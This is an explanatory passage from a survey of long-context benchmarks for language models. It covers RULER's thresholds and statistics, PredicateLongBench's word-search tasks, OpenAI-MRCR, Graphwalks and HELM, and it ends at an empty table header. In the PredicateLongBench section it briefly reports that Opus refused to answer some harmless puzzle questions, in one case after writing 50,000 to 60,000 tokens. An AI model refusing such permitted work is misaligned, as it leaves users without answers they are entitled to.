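Hsieh and colleagues tested 17 models, all with advertised windows of at least 32K tokens. Their results showed how little the needle test had revealed. At 32K, 15 of the models found a single needle in Graham's essays at least 97% of the time, but only ten had a RULER average above the threshold. An eleventh, a version of Llama 3 with its window extended to a million tokens, missed the threshold by 0.2 points. Later models have done much better.

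The gap was even clearer in models that found the single needle almost every time at 128K:

| Model | Advertised window | Single needle in essays, 128K | RULER, 4K | RULER, 32K | RULER, 128K | Effective length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1M | 100.0 | 96.7 | 95.9 | 94.4 | over 128K |
| GPT-4 | 128K | 100.0 | 96.6 | 93.2 | 81.2 | 64K |
| GLM4 9B | 1M | 100.0 | 94.7 | 89.9 | 83.1 | 64K |
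| Llama 3.1 8B | 128K | 99.6 | 95.5 | 87.4 | 77.0 | 32K |
| Yi 34B | 200K | 100.0 | 93.3 | 87.5 | 77.3 | 32K |
| LWM 7B | 1M | 100.0 | 82.3 | 69.1 | 65.0 | under 4K |

Gemini 1.5 Pro was the only one of the 17 models that stayed above the threshold at every length. LWM, an open model trained on inputs of up to a million tokens, never reached it, even though it found every needle. GPT-4 also had a perfect needle score, although Kamradt had found that the same version got worse above 73,000 tokens. RULER may be easier because the model is told in advance to look for magic numbers and is given the start of the answer.

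Models lost accuracy on different families of tasks, which the average score alone does not show. Between 4K and 128K, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 99.9% to 92.6% on the needle tasks but from 97.0% to 36.2% on the word-counting tasks. GPT-4 lost about 15 points on the needle tasks, 19 on word counting, and almost nothing on variable tracking.

Training on longer inputs did not always improve results. The version of LWM trained on up to a million tokens did worse at 256K than the one trained on up to about half a million. Larger models seemed to do better. Among three Yi models with the same training data and context window, the largest scored much higher than the smallest at 4K, and its score fell less as the input grew.

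### How Yi-34B failed

Hsieh and colleagues examined Yi-34B, an open model from the Chinese company 01.AI, to find out what goes wrong in long inputs. They gave it harder versions of the tasks and inputs of up to 256K tokens, which is longer than its 200K context window.

When similar needles filled the whole input, the model's accuracy at 256K was about 40 points lower than with a single needle. It often returned a value located near the right one, so it seems to have found roughly the right area but not the exact line. In inputs of more than 128K, it also sometimes left out some of an identifier's 32 digits.

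Yi also returned incomplete lists. Its accuracy dropped by about 15 points when it had to retrieve eight needles instead of one. When several values shared a key, it often repeated some of them and left out others. A person using such a model to collect every mention of something would get a plausible list with no sign that items were missing.

The most striking error was copying text from the input. In the variable-tracking and common-words tasks, the input begins with a small solved example. At 128K tokens, Yi copied more than 80% of its common-words answers from that example, which it never did in short inputs. When the researchers removed the example, Yi copied the beginning of the list instead. They suspect this is because models give the first tokens of an input a large share of their attention, whatever those tokens are. LWM and another open model, LongAlpaca, also copied, but Mixtral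 did so less.

Models that didn't copy made other mistakes when counting words. Mistral 7B sometimes answered with words like "the" and "a", which are the most common in English but not in the list. In variable tracking, Yi returned nothing or named variables from another chain, and it did worse as the researchers added links or chains.

On the question-answering tasks, RULER compared Yi's accuracy with its accuracy when given the questions without any paragraphs. As the number of paragraphs increased, Yi's accuracy fell toward that level. Some of its answers were unrelated to the question, and others matched the ones it gave without the paragraphs. In the longest inputs, Yi benefited little from the evidence, even though the right paragraph was still there.

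A wrong answer on these tasks doesn't show whether the model failed to find the paragraph or found it and misused it. *RULERv2*, the benchmark's successor, therefore uses three kinds of task, each progressing from basic lookup to problem solving. Models did better when they first looked up the relevant information and then solved the problem than when they did both in one step. All 31 models tested, including those with million-token windows, still lost accuracy as the input grew.

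## What a RULER score does and does not establish

A sharp fall in a model's RULER score between 4K and 128K is good evidence that the model has trouble with long inputs. Hsieh and colleagues chose tasks that most models could already do at 4K, so a low score at 128K seldom means that the task itself was too hard. Qwen2 72B, for example, scored 96.9% at 4K and 53.7% at 128K, so it could follow the instructions and copy out a number when the input was short.

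What a low RULER score means depends on whether the tested length fits within the model's window. Hsieh and colleagues tested every model at up to 128K, even those with windows of 32K. DBRX, an open model with a 32K window, scored 95.1% at 4K, 63.1% at 32K and zero at 128K. The score at 32K shows a weakness within the advertised window, while the zero at 128K shows only that the input was too long for the model.

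People often draw stronger conclusions from a model's effective length or its average score, and those are less secure.

### The 85.6% threshold

GradientAI's long-window version of Llama 3 70B scored 90.8% at 16K and 85.4% at 32K. The second score is 0.2 points below the threshold, so the model's effective length is 16K instead of 32K.

Chance alone could produce a difference that small. Each score rests on 500 examples of 13 tasks, or 6,500 examples. If the model has an 85.4% chance of getting each one right, the standard error (the typical amount by which luck shifts the score) is:

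√(0.854 × 0.146 / 6,500) ≈ 0.004, or about 0.4 percentage points

The shortfall is only half that. If the model's true score is exactly 85.4%, it would score above the threshold on about three in ten new sets of examples, which would double its effective length.

The leaderboard that Hsieh and colleagues maintain has other close cases. These are five of its models:

| Model | 4K | 32K | 64K | 128K | Effective length | Share of 4K score kept at 128K |
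|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 96.5 | 94.8 | 88.4 | 66.6 | 64K | 69% |
| Mistral Large 2411 | 96.4 | 94.0 | 85.9 | 48.1 | 64K | 50% |
| Command R+ 0824 | 96.0 | 92.4 | 85.4 | 64.6 | 32K | 67% |
| GradientAI Llama 3 70B | 95.1 | 85.4 | 80.9 | 72.1 | 16K | 76% |
| LWM 7B | 82.3 | 69.1 | 68.1 | 65.0 | under 4K | 79% |

Mistral Large scores half a point higher than Command R+ at 64K, which gives it twice the effective length, but it scores 16.5 points lower at 128K. GradientAI's model has the best 128K score in this table, yet its effective length is only 16K. Effective length is therefore a poor basis for choosing among these models for 128K inputs.

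Effective length conflates a model's overall performance with how well it handles longer inputs. LWM's effective length is "under 4K", yet it keeps 79% of its 4K score at 128K. Llama 3.1 70B has an effective length of 64K and keeps 69%. At 128K, the two models' scores are less than two points apart. The share of its score that a model keeps would be no better as a single measure, because a model that scored 10% at every length would keep 100%. The scores at all six lengths are much more informative than either figure.

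The threshold also depends on the tasks. In an appendix, Hsieh and colleagues calculate an effective length for each family of tasks, using Llama 2's score on that family as the threshold. GradientAI's model then has an effective length of 8K for word counting, 16K for needle retrieval, 64K for variable tracking and over 128K for question answering. The last figure is less impressive than it looks, because the threshold for question answering was only 49.7%. For base models, which have had no training to follow instructions, the overall threshold is 79.4% instead of 85.6%, so their effective lengths are not comparable with those of chat models.

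Some effective lengths on the leaderboard don't follow the rule. Qwen3-14B has a listed effective length of over 128K, although it scored 85.1% at 128K, and Qwen3-4B is listed at 64K, where it scored 77.8%. Developers supplied some of the leaderboard's results themselves, including those for Qwen3-14B.

### What an average leaves out

Two models with similar RULER averages can suit different tasks. At 128K tokens, GLM4 9B averaged 83.1% and GPT-4 averaged 81.2%. But GLM4 scored 94.4% on the needle tasks and 49.7% on word counting, while GPT-4 scored 84.8% and 79.7%. GLM4 would be the better choice for finding a clause in a contract, and GPT-4 for tasks that resemble counting.

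The average also doesn't show where in the input a model fails. Suppose one model misses every needle in a certain tenth of the input and finds all the others, while a second model misses one needle in ten at random. Both score 90% on a single-needle task with evenly spread needles. A user could catch many of the second model's errors by asking again in different words, but the first model would keep missing anything in that tenth of the input.

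Even without a blind spot, a score that looks high may be too low for the job. Suppose a model gets 95% of single lookups right, and someone asks it to fill in a form that requires 20 of them. If the errors are independent, the chance that the whole form is correct is:

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

At 99% per lookup, the chance would be 82%. But errors may cluster, for instance because some documents are much harder than others. In the extreme case, the model would get everything right in 95% of the documents and everything wrong in the rest, so 95% of the forms would be correct. A RULER score doesn't show how much errors cluster.

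RULER's partial credit has a similar effect. In the multi-value task, a model that leaves out one of the four numbers in a fifth of its answers still scores 95%.

### Limitations that the paper acknowledges

Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge much of this in their list of four limitations, including the lack of a breakdown by position. They planned to let testers control where the key information appears.

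The RULER paper also warns against taking a high score at 4K tokens as proof that a model handles short inputs perfectly. Models did much worse on harder versions of the tasks even when inputs were short, but the paper leaves those results out. Levy and colleagues showed with true-or-false problems that a few thousand tokens were enough to make models of that time reason worse.

A RULER score can also depend on how the prompts are worded. Hsieh and colleagues did only preliminary tests of different wordings, and they hardly varied other settings, such as the length of the variable names or the number of made-up words.

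The most serious limitation is that the RULER paper doesn't show that RULER scores correlate with performance on realistic tasks. Variable tracking may be a reasonable stand-in for following people through a text, and word counting for summarizing it, but the researchers couldn't check this because too few realistic long tasks were easy to grade. The paper recommends RULER as a convenient check of behavior and says it should not be preferred over more realistic tests such as NoCha, which asks about whole novels.

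The choice of benchmark can change which model scores higher. *LoongRL* tested the same models on RULER and on five collections of questions about Wikipedia passages, stories and research papers, with inputs of 4K to 64K tokens. On RULER, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct beat R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a related model trained on long written-out reasoning, by 92.5% to 82.0% at 32K and by 82.3% to 60.2% at 64K. On the document questions, however, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B averaged 64.9 and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct averaged 53.1.

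This is likely because most of the document questions require combining several facts, which the reasoning model had been trained to do, while most RULER tasks only require finding them. One such reversal doesn't make RULER uninformative, but a model's lead on it is weak evidence that the model will also lead on work that involves more than lookup.

### Different tests under the same name

At 128K, the full test has 6,500 inputs of about 128,000 tokens each, or some 830 million tokens for one model at one length. That is probably why many testers run less than the full test.

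The simplest way to reduce the work of running RULER is to use fewer examples. According to LLM Reference, a site that collects RULER scores from model cards (the descriptions that developers publish with their models), Alibaba used 20 examples per task for some of its Qwen models, or 260 per context length. One of these models scored 93.9% at 128K. The standard error of that score is about 1.5 points, compared with 0.3 if the full 6,500 examples were used. A difference of a point or two between two such scores could easily be due to chance.

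Other testers leave out tasks. *Encoding Context into LLM Weights* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) reports results for three of RULER's thirteen tasks, all with a single needle. The tests used 100 examples per task and inputs of 1,024 tokens, a quarter of RULER's shortest standard length. The paper is about a method for storing a text in a model's weights instead of its input. For comparison, four models were also given the text in their input, and all four scored 100% on all three tasks.

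Short inputs made sense for that experiment because even these were difficult for the new method. With Qwen3.5-27B, it found the needle in only 29% of the third task's examples. But the ordinary models' 100% scores show almost nothing about performance on long inputs, so quoting them as "100% on RULER" would be very misleading.

Cutting an input to fit a model's window can also change the model's score. In *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian & International Open-source LLMs*, Sassella, Chizzola and colleagues (2026) used RULER and other benchmarks to compare an Italian model with others of similar size. They tested at 4K, 16K and 32K. They shortened any input that was longer than a model's window, and they note that the needle might or might not be in the part that remained.

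If a model with a 4K window is given an eighth of a 32K input, and the needles are spread evenly, it can find at most about one in eight of them, however good it is at lookup. But an eighth of the text usually has the same three most frequent words as the whole, so the model could get full marks on the frequent-words task "at 32K" after reading only 4K. Its average score would depend on how the tester cut the text as much as on the model's ability.

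Sassella and colleagues found that EngGPT2, which has a 32K window, did best at 32K among the Italian models. Three of its four Italian rivals have windows of 4K, 8K and 16K, so they never received the whole input. The result can help someone choose among these models for long documents, but for those three it mostly confirms that their windows are smaller.

Testers also change the prompt, for example by using NVIDIA's mode without the answer prefix, which lets a model reason before it answers. They may also change how they collect answers. *LoongRL* averaged over eight randomly sampled answers per question for reasoning models but used no random sampling for the others. Reasoning lets a model go through the input step by step and check a list before returning it, so its score may well be higher than with the original prompt. Allowing this is fair because people use these models with reasoning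 switched on, but part of any improvement over an older score may come from the prompt.

A small change to one task can also affect a model's score. FILM-7B's developers, whose results are on the RULER leaderboard, left out the solved example that normally comes before the common-words list. Yi-34B had copied most of its answers from that example at 128K tokens, so a model that does the same might score higher or lower without it.

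Finally, a RULER score may partly reflect training on similar tasks. The training data for *LoongRL* included 1,024 lookup exercises built like RULER's, with 20 keys or 20 values hidden in a book. After training, the 7B model's RULER score at 128K rose from 69.4% to 76.8%. The exercises were only about 16K tokens long, so the model did learn something that carried over to longer inputs, but some of the gain may come from familiarity with this type of question.

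A RULER score means little unless reported with the input length, tasks, number of examples and prompt. Scores from different testers are comparable only if these match.

### Scores in 2026

Recent models with long windows score about as high at 128K and beyond as the best models of 2024 did at much shorter lengths. *A.X K2*, the model card for a large open model from the Korean phone company SK Telecom, reports scores of 97.5% at 4K, 92.7% at 128K and 86.6% at 256K. NVIDIA (2026) reported 94.7% for Nemotron 3 Ultra at a million tokens. Gemini 1.5 Pro, the best model in the original RULER paper, scored 94.4% at 128K.

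At this level, RULER is close to saturated, so it no longer separates the leading models. In its announcement of the smaller Nemotron 3 Super, NVIDIA highlights that the model outperforms Qwen3.5-122B on RULER at a million tokens. *NemoTron SOTA test 2*, a reposted copy of the model card, lists the scores as 91.75% and 91.33%. Even with 6,500 examples for each model, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.5 points, which is larger than the 0.42-point lead.

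The same models differ more on AA-LCR, a test of reasoning about long documents from the company Artificial Analysis, where Qwen3.5-122B leads by 66.9% to 58.3%. Scores are also generally much lower than on RULER. A.X K2 scores 66.0% and Nemotron 3 Ultra 65.4%, so both answer about a third of the questions incorrectly despite RULER scores above 90%. NVIDIA (2026) lists only AA-LCR under "Long Context" in the August model card for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, with a score of 52.0%.

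The last few points of a RULER score may also have little to do with length. At 128K, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 99.6% on the needle tasks, 100% on variable tracking, 90.9% on word counting and 74.1% on question answering. The two question-answering tasks accounted for about 70% of the points it lost. It scored only 81.9% on them at 4K, so most of that loss was already present with short inputs. A model that scored 100% on the other eleven tasks and 80% on these two would average 96.9%. A model that improves from 95% to 97% may therefore only have become better at answering questions from Wikipedia paragraphs.

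RULER still separates models that are further apart. A copy of the Nemotron 3 Super card lists RULER scores for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b of 52.3% at 256K tokens and 22.3% at a million, both beyond that model's 128K window. On AA-LCR, gpt-oss-120b scores 51.0%, only about seven points below Nemotron 3 Super, so the huge gap on RULER is little evidence of how far apart the two models are on shorter documents.

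Base models also differ widely. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Super 120B A12B Base BF16*, a copy of the base version's model card, gives a score of 89.0% at 128K, while two rival base models score 57.6% and 63.6%. At a million tokens, the Nemotron base model scores 74.4%, below the finished version's 91.75%, although NVIDIA used different test software for the two. Among small models, scores at 64K range from 85.8% to 95.4% in NVIDIA's table for Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, as LLM Reference quotes it.

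### Why developers still use it

RULER's main advantage is that a tester can change one thing at a time, such as lengthening the input while keeping the needle and the question the same, or adding distractors at a fixed length, and measure the effect. Because a program generates the test, nobody has to write questions or judge the answers, so a new version takes little work to make, even if running it on long inputs takes a lot of compute.

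What a model memorized in training is little help on RULER, except on the two question-answering tasks. In the needle tasks, a program makes up the keys, so a model cannot have learned their magic numbers in training the way it might have learned the plot of a famous novel from the book and its summaries. A correct answer on these tasks is therefore good evidence that the model found the number in the input.

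Testers can also make the tasks harder as models improve, for example by lengthening the chains of variables or using words whose frequencies are closer together. Hsieh and colleagues suggested doing this for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The leading models' scores could then differ again, but they would not be comparable with the scores developers have already published.

Hsieh and colleagues describe RULER as a way of "sanity-checking" models on tasks with a known upper limit. High scores are hard to interpret, but that matters less for this purpose, because the tester is looking for low ones. *LoongRL* reports that R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model trained on long written-out reasoning, scored 18.9% on RULER at 16K and 0.9% at 128K, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 92.3% and 69.4%. A standard mathematics test alone would not have revealed this weakness, because R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 92.8% on it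 and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 76.0%.

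## PredicateLongBench and other tests that vary difficulty as well as length

RULER's standard test varies the input length while keeping most tasks about equally hard. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PREDICATELONGBENCH*, Jain and Velingker (2026) instead keep the input at about 128K tokens and change the task in one respect at a time. Some of these changes lowered leading models' scores from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Both researchers work at NVIDIA, which also developed RULER.

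### A word search in 128K tokens

In PredicateLongBench, the model gets a long list of words and has to find a run of neighboring words that follows a rule. Here is an invented example with ten words, in which the task is to find five neighboring words in alphabetical order:

tulip, lemon, apple, barge, candle, dune, ember, cactus, rope, kite

The answer is "apple, barge, candle, dune, ember". The run stops there because "lemon" and "cactus", the words on either side, break the order.

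Each list in the benchmark contains about 26,000 words, which are random strings of eight letters. A program inserts one run of five words in alphabetical order at a random place. Any five random words in a row have a 1 in 120 chance of being in alphabetical order, so a list this long would contain roughly 200 other runs by chance. The program removes these by swapping words until only the intended run is left.

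Another group of tasks has a rule for each word. For example, the first word must end in "on", the second must begin with "ap", and each of the next three words has its own rule. In the list above, "lemon, apple" would satisfy the first two rules.

Jain and Velingker tested six models on 100 lists per task. These are the percentages of correct answers, with reasoning set to high for the first three models:

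| Task | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GLM 5.1 | MiniMax 2.7 | Qwen 3.5 397B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter rules, any match | 87 | 95 | 93 | 76 | 50 | 45 |
| Letter rules, all matches | 99 | 93 | 59 | 73 | 30 | 43 |
| Letter rules, all matches, with decoys | 7 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Alphabetical run of five | 97 | 62 | 43 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Longest alphabetical run | 23 | 12 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
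| Run of five, 8 scattered decoys | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Run of five, 8 clustered decoys | 98 | 70 | 64 | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| Run of five within one of 20 lists | 1 | 2 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last three columns show open models, which did fairly well on the letter rules without decoys and failed at almost everything else. All six models date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do much better.

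### Rules about pairs of words

Alphabetical order was harder than the letter rules for every model except Opus. GPT-5.4 scored 95% on the letter rules and 62% on alphabetical order. With reasoning switched off, it still scored 96% on the letter rules but only 2% on alphabetical order. Jain and Velingker suggest that a model can check a letter rule one word at a time, but has to compare neighbouring words to check alphabetical order.

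The two tasks also differ in how easily a partial match reveals the answer. In the basic letter-rule task, the program removes any other word that satisfies one of the five rules, so a model that finds a single word ending in "on" has found the answer. This is close to an ordinary needle test, which would explain why GPT-5.4 can do it without reasoning. In the alphabetical-run task, finding two words in order doesn't identify the answer, because any two neighboring words have an even chance of being in order.

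### Near-misses

For the letter rules, the decoys are words that satisfy one rule but don't belong to the answer. The program makes 5% of the list decoys for each of the five rules, so a quarter of all words satisfy one of the rules. Only one run of words satisfies all five in the right order. With these decoys, Opus fell from 99% to 7% and GPT-5.4 from 93% to 5%, probably because a word ending in "on" no longer identifies the answer when hundreds of others end the same way.

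In the alphabetical-order test, a decoy is a run of five words with two swapped, such as "apple, barge, dune, candle, ember". Scattering eight decoys through the list reduced Opus's score from 97% to 1% and GPT-5.4's from 62% to 0%.

This second result is hard to explain. By the recipe in the paper's appendix, a decoy and the words on either side of it form a block of seven random words. The alphabetically last of the seven comes first, the alphabetically first comes last, and the five between them are in order except for one swap. Seven words can stand in 5,040 different orders, and 10 of those fit the description. A list of 26,000 random words should therefore contain about 50 such blocks by chance:

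26,000 × 10 / 5,040 ≈ 52

So the ordinary lists, on which Opus scored 97%, should already contain some 50 near-misses of this kind, and it is unclear why eight more would make the task almost impossible. Perhaps the lists with decoys differed from the ordinary ones in a way the paper doesn't describe. Until this is explained, the result is weaker evidence about near-misses than the result for the letter rules.

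Another version splits the words into 20 numbered lists and places a run of five words in alphabetical order across each border between two lists. The model has to return the only run that lies within a single list. A model that ignored the borders would find 20 equally good runs and pick the right one 5% of the time. Gemini scored 10%, and the other models scored 2% or less.

### All matches instead of any

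A model asked for all matches has to go through the entire list, while one asked for any match can stop at the first it finds. In this benchmark there is only one match, so the correct answer is the same for both questions.

When models were asked for all matches on the letter rules, Gemini's accuracy fell from 93% to 59% and MiniMax's from 50% to 30%. GPT-5.4, GLM and Qwen lost only two or three points each, which could be chance with 100 lists, although Jain and Velingker report that most models lost a lot of accuracy. The exact wording of the prompt is uncertain, because the appendix's prompt for this version still asks for "any one" sequence.

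Opus's score rose instead, from 87% to 99%, and from 53% to 90% with reasoning off. The gain came from fewer refusals to answer, so it doesn't show that Opus searches better when it has to find everything. All of its failures on the easier version were refusals rather than wrong runs, so the 87% understates its ability.

The alphabetical task has a similar variant, in which the model must find the longest run without being told that it is five words long. Opus's score dropped from 97% to 23% and GPT-5.4's from 62% to 12%, although the lists were of the same kind and the answer was still a run of five. A model that doesn't know the run's length must check the rest of the list to be sure of its answer, while remembering the longest run so far.

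### Scattered and clustered decoys

When the researchers placed the eight alphabetical decoys close to the right run instead of scattering them, accuracy recovered completely. Opus scored 98%, and GPT-5.4 and Gemini scored higher than they had without any decoys. Jain and Velingker conclude that the decoys are hard only when they are spread over a long input. They suspect that a cluster stands out, which lets a model go to that region and compare the candidates.

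If so, the cluster is a clue to where the answer is. Results from real documents support this. The researchers also turned novels, news articles, legal texts and other documents of up to 365K tokens into lists of words. Models had to find the longest alphabetical run that occurred by accident in each list, given its length of six to ten words. Opus scored 61% without decoys and 93% with clustered ones. GPT-5.4 rose from 36% to 68% and Gemini from 6% to 56%. If clustering only removed the harm done by decoys, scores should have returned to their level without decoys. They rose far above it, so comparing scattered and clustered decoys doesn't isolate the effect of distance.

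Scattered decoys lowered scores much less in real documents than in random lists. Opus fell to 49%, GPT-5.4 stayed at 36% and Gemini scored 11%. The researchers suggest that real words help models tell the runs apart.

### More words in the same number of tokens

Shorter words take fewer tokens, so more of them fit in the same number of tokens. Jain and Velingker used shorter words to raise the word count from about 26,000 to 60,000 while keeping the input at 128K tokens. They tested only GPT-5.4, which they allowed to write up to 128K tokens. Its accuracy on the alphabetical task fell from 92% to 10%.

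The input had 2.3 times as many places where the run could be, but the model's error rate rose from 8% to 90%. So the number of tokens in an input can be a poor measure of how much a model has to search. In ordinary data too, a table of short product codes may contain many more entries than a report with the same number of tokens.

### The output limit

In the main results, a model could write at most 16,384 tokens, including its reasoning. The list takes about 128K tokens, so a model could copy out no more than an eighth of it and had less than one output token for each word. Opus found the run in 97% of the lists, so it must have done most of the search without writing it down.

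Jain and Velingker report that models failed mainly because they ran out of output tokens, so the low scores may reflect the output limit as much as the models' ability to handle long inputs. When GPT-5.4 could write 128K tokens, its score on the basic alphabetical task rose from 62% to 92%. The limit may therefore account for most of Opus's 35-point lead over GPT-5.4 in the table.

The researchers also applied the 16K-token limit differently to different models. They gave Opus and Gemini a reasoning budget of about 12K tokens, which left room for an answer within the limit. They let GPT-5.4 write up to 128K tokens, with no comparable budget to keep its responses short, and afterwards marked every response over 16K as wrong.

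A higher limit helped more on some tasks than on others. GPT-5.4 became much better at finding the longest run but still did much worse than on the basic task. With scattered decoys or 20 lists, it hardly improved even at 128K. The researchers also gave Opus 64K tokens for five questions on which it had run out of tokens. It ran out again on some, and on others it wrote 50,000 to 60,000 tokens and then refused to answer.

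The output limit of 128K tokens may also matter in the test with shorter words. It allows about five tokens per word when the list has 26,000 words and about two when it has 60,000, so a model that checks the list in writing would have to be much more concise with the longer list.

The open models' written reasoning shows how they used up their tokens. Sometimes a model reached the right place in the list, but its reasoning became uncertain and it kept repeating the same line. In other cases it copied out large parts of the list, and changing the prompt didn't prevent this.

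### One length, many scores

At about 128K tokens, GPT-5.4 scored 95%, 62%, 12% or zero, depending on what it had to find. By RULER's threshold of 85.6%, GPT-5.4's effective length would be at least 128K tokens for the letter rules but shorter for alphabetical order. So no single number of tokens describes how much text GPT-5.4 can use. This holds even without the puzzling result with scattered decoys. It also holds after allowing for the output limit, because finding the longest run was still much harder than the basic task when the model could write 128K tokens.

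The random lists all have about the same length, so the results can't show whether length contributed to these failures. A model that fails with 26,000 words might succeed with 500, but finding out would require a matched comparison with shorter lists.

### OpenAI-MRCR

OpenAI-MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution) tests whether a model can tell apart several nearly identical parts of a long input. Google introduced the task in its Gemini 1.5 report, and OpenAI later published an open version.

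The input is a long artificial conversation in which a user keeps asking for short texts on various topics. Several of the requests are identical, for example "write a poem about tapirs", and each gets a different poem. At the end, the model has to reproduce one of them, such as the second poem about tapirs, after a given string of random characters. Searching for "tapirs" would find all the tapir poems, so the model has to work out their order too.

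As Mai and Attia explain, a response without the random string scores zero. Otherwise, a standard Python function compares it with the correct text:

score = 2 × matching characters / total characters in both texts

Suppose the poem has 1,000 characters and the model returns only the first 600. It scores 2 × 600 / 1,600, or 75%. So an average of 75% could mean that a model got a quarter of the poems wrong, or that it cut many of them short.

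The hardest common version has eight identical requests, however long the conversation is. A lower score on longer conversations therefore can't come from having more poems to put in order, but the model does have more conversation of the same kind to search.

Scores have risen very quickly. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), a survey from March, quotes OpenAI's results for GPT-5.4, which fell from 97.3% at 4K to 8K tokens to 86.0% at 64K to 128K and 36.6% near a million. When it launched GPT-6 Astra in September, OpenAI published scores for that model and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol:

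| Input length | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256K–512K | 57.5 | 91.5 | 100.0 |
| 512K–1M | 36.6 | 73.8 | 96.3 |

At these lengths, GPT-6 Astra has almost no room left to improve, so the eight-request version is close to saturated for the best models. The scores for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra are each model's best across all reasoning settings, so a user with a lower setting may get worse results.

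Newer models don't always do better. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released in April 2026, was worse at finding multiple needles than Opus 4.6, according to allthings.how's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*.

As with RULER, scores from different testers are hard to compare. *Long Context Benchmarks* found three scores for GPT-5.2 with eight requests: 77.0%, 70.0% and 63.9%. The first covers inputs of 128K to 256K tokens. The other two are lower even though they also include shorter inputs, which would normally raise the average. The testers used different reasoning settings and averaging methods, which may explain the difference.

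### Graphwalks

OpenAI's Graphwalks tests whether a model can follow connections. The input describes a network as a list of one-way links. A very small one might be:

A → B, A → C, B → D, C → E, F → D

One type of question asks for the parents of a node, which are all the nodes that link to it. The parents of D are B and F. The other type asks for a breadth-first search, in which the model starts at a node and follows all links outward for a given number of steps. Two steps from A lead to D and E. In a real test the links are scattered through a very long list, and the links needed for the second step depend on the result of the first.

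The score is F1, which combines precision (the share of the returned nodes that are correct) with recall (the share of the correct nodes that the model returned):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the correct answer has four nodes and a model returns five, three of which are correct, its precision is 60%, its recall is 75% and its F1 is about 67%. Unlike on RULER, including wrong nodes lowers the score.

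Agentpedia, a website that quotes Anthropic's system card from June 2026, gives these results for breadth-first search:

| Model | 256K | 1M |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 91.1 | 79.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.9 | 68.1 |

Both models did worse at a million tokens. But the network grows along with the text, as Chroma objected, so the 12-point drop for Mythos 5 doesn't show how much length alone hurts performance.

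Comparing tasks at a single length avoids this problem. At a million tokens, Mythos 5 scored 97.5 on finding a node's parents, 18 points more than on breadth-first search. Finding parents means looking up every link that ends in a given node, whereas breadth-first search requires several lookups that depend on one another. As with PredicateLongBench, the score at a given length depends heavily on the task.

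### HELM Long Context

Since the choice of task matters so much, a comparison of models needs more than one. In September 2025, Mai and Attia introduced HELM Long Context, a leaderboard from Stanford University that gives all models the same five tasks:

| Task | What the model does | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| RULER SQuAD | Answers a question from one relevant paragraph among many | Whether the reply contains the answer |
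| RULER HotPotQA | Combines information from more than one paragraph | Whether the reply contains the answer |
| ∞Bench En.MC | Answers a multiple-choice question about a novel's plot | Exact match |
| ∞Bench En.Sum | Summarizes a novel's plot | Overlap with a reference summary |
| OpenAI-MRCR | Reproduces one of several texts written for identical requests | Similarity to the correct text |

They wanted recent tasks with very long inputs relevant to real use, and models could still improve on many of the tasks they chose. From RULER they took only the two question-answering tasks, where Gemini 1.5 Pro had lost most of the points it lost on the benchmark. As in document retrieval, only some of the passages in these tasks are relevant.

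Novels are closer to what people give a model than random words or magic numbers are. ∞Bench replaces the names of main characters and other prominent names in its novels to make it harder for a model to answer from memory, though a model might still recognize the plot.

The summary task is scored with ROUGE-L, a weaker measure based on the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in the model's summary and the reference, even with other words in between. An accurate plot summary worded differently from the reference can score lower than one that copies typical phrases but gets an event wrong.

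Mai and Attia tested ten models from five organizations, with context windows of 300K to 10 million tokens. They limited inputs to 128K tokens so that every model could read them in full, which avoids the problem of shortened inputs in some RULER comparisons. But they counted tokens by splitting the text at spaces, which in effect counts words. At three-quarters of a word per token, 128,000 words are about 171,000 ordinary tokens, so a "128K" input on HELM is considerably longer than one on RULER's own leaderboard.

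Each task has 100 examples. For a model that gets half of the answers right, the standard error is 5 percentage points, so small differences on a single task may be due to chance. HELM also has no matched comparison with shorter inputs, so a low score could mean that the task is hard for the model at any length.

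## Longer inputs when the model can recite every needed fact

A model might repeat word for word that Lena buys 7 bags of 12 rolls and gives away 15, but still fail to work out that she has 69 left. Most of the benchmarks described so far can't be used to distinguish this failure from a failure to find the facts in the input. In October 2025, Du and colleagues tried to separate the two by testing, in separate runs, whether models could recite the evidence exactly and whether they could solve the problem.

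Levy and colleagues had already found signs that longer inputs hurt performance partly because models had trouble finding the facts. When models were asked to write out their reasoning, they left out more of the key facts as inputs grew, and the odds of a wrong answer were about three times as high when the reasoning was incomplete. With longer inputs, models also more often answered "false" or said the text didn't contain enough information. But a model may leave out a fact it could have found, so these results don't show how much of the harm came from trouble finding facts.

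### Evidence, filler and question

Du and colleagues took short problems, split each into evidence and a question, and inserted up to 30,000 tokens of filler between the two. They kept the evidence in one piece at the very start, where they expected models to find it most easily. The layout resembles a long chat in which the user asks about something from much earlier. They used four tasks:

| Task | Evidence at the start | Question at the end |
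|---|---|---|
| Variable summation | The values of 50 variables | The sum of three of them |
| GSM8K | A school math problem with worked steps | What to calculate |
| MMLU | The text of an exam question | Four answer options |
| HumanEval | The beginning of a function and a description of what it should do | An instruction to write the code |

The main experiment used Paul Graham's essays as filler and two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B with a window of 128K tokens and Mistral-7B with one of 32K. In the recitation runs, the model had to copy out the evidence and the question word for word, and any difference from the original counted as a failure. These are the percentages of problems that each model recited and solved:

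| Model and task | Recited, no filler | Recited, 30K filler | Solved, no filler | Solved, 30K filler |
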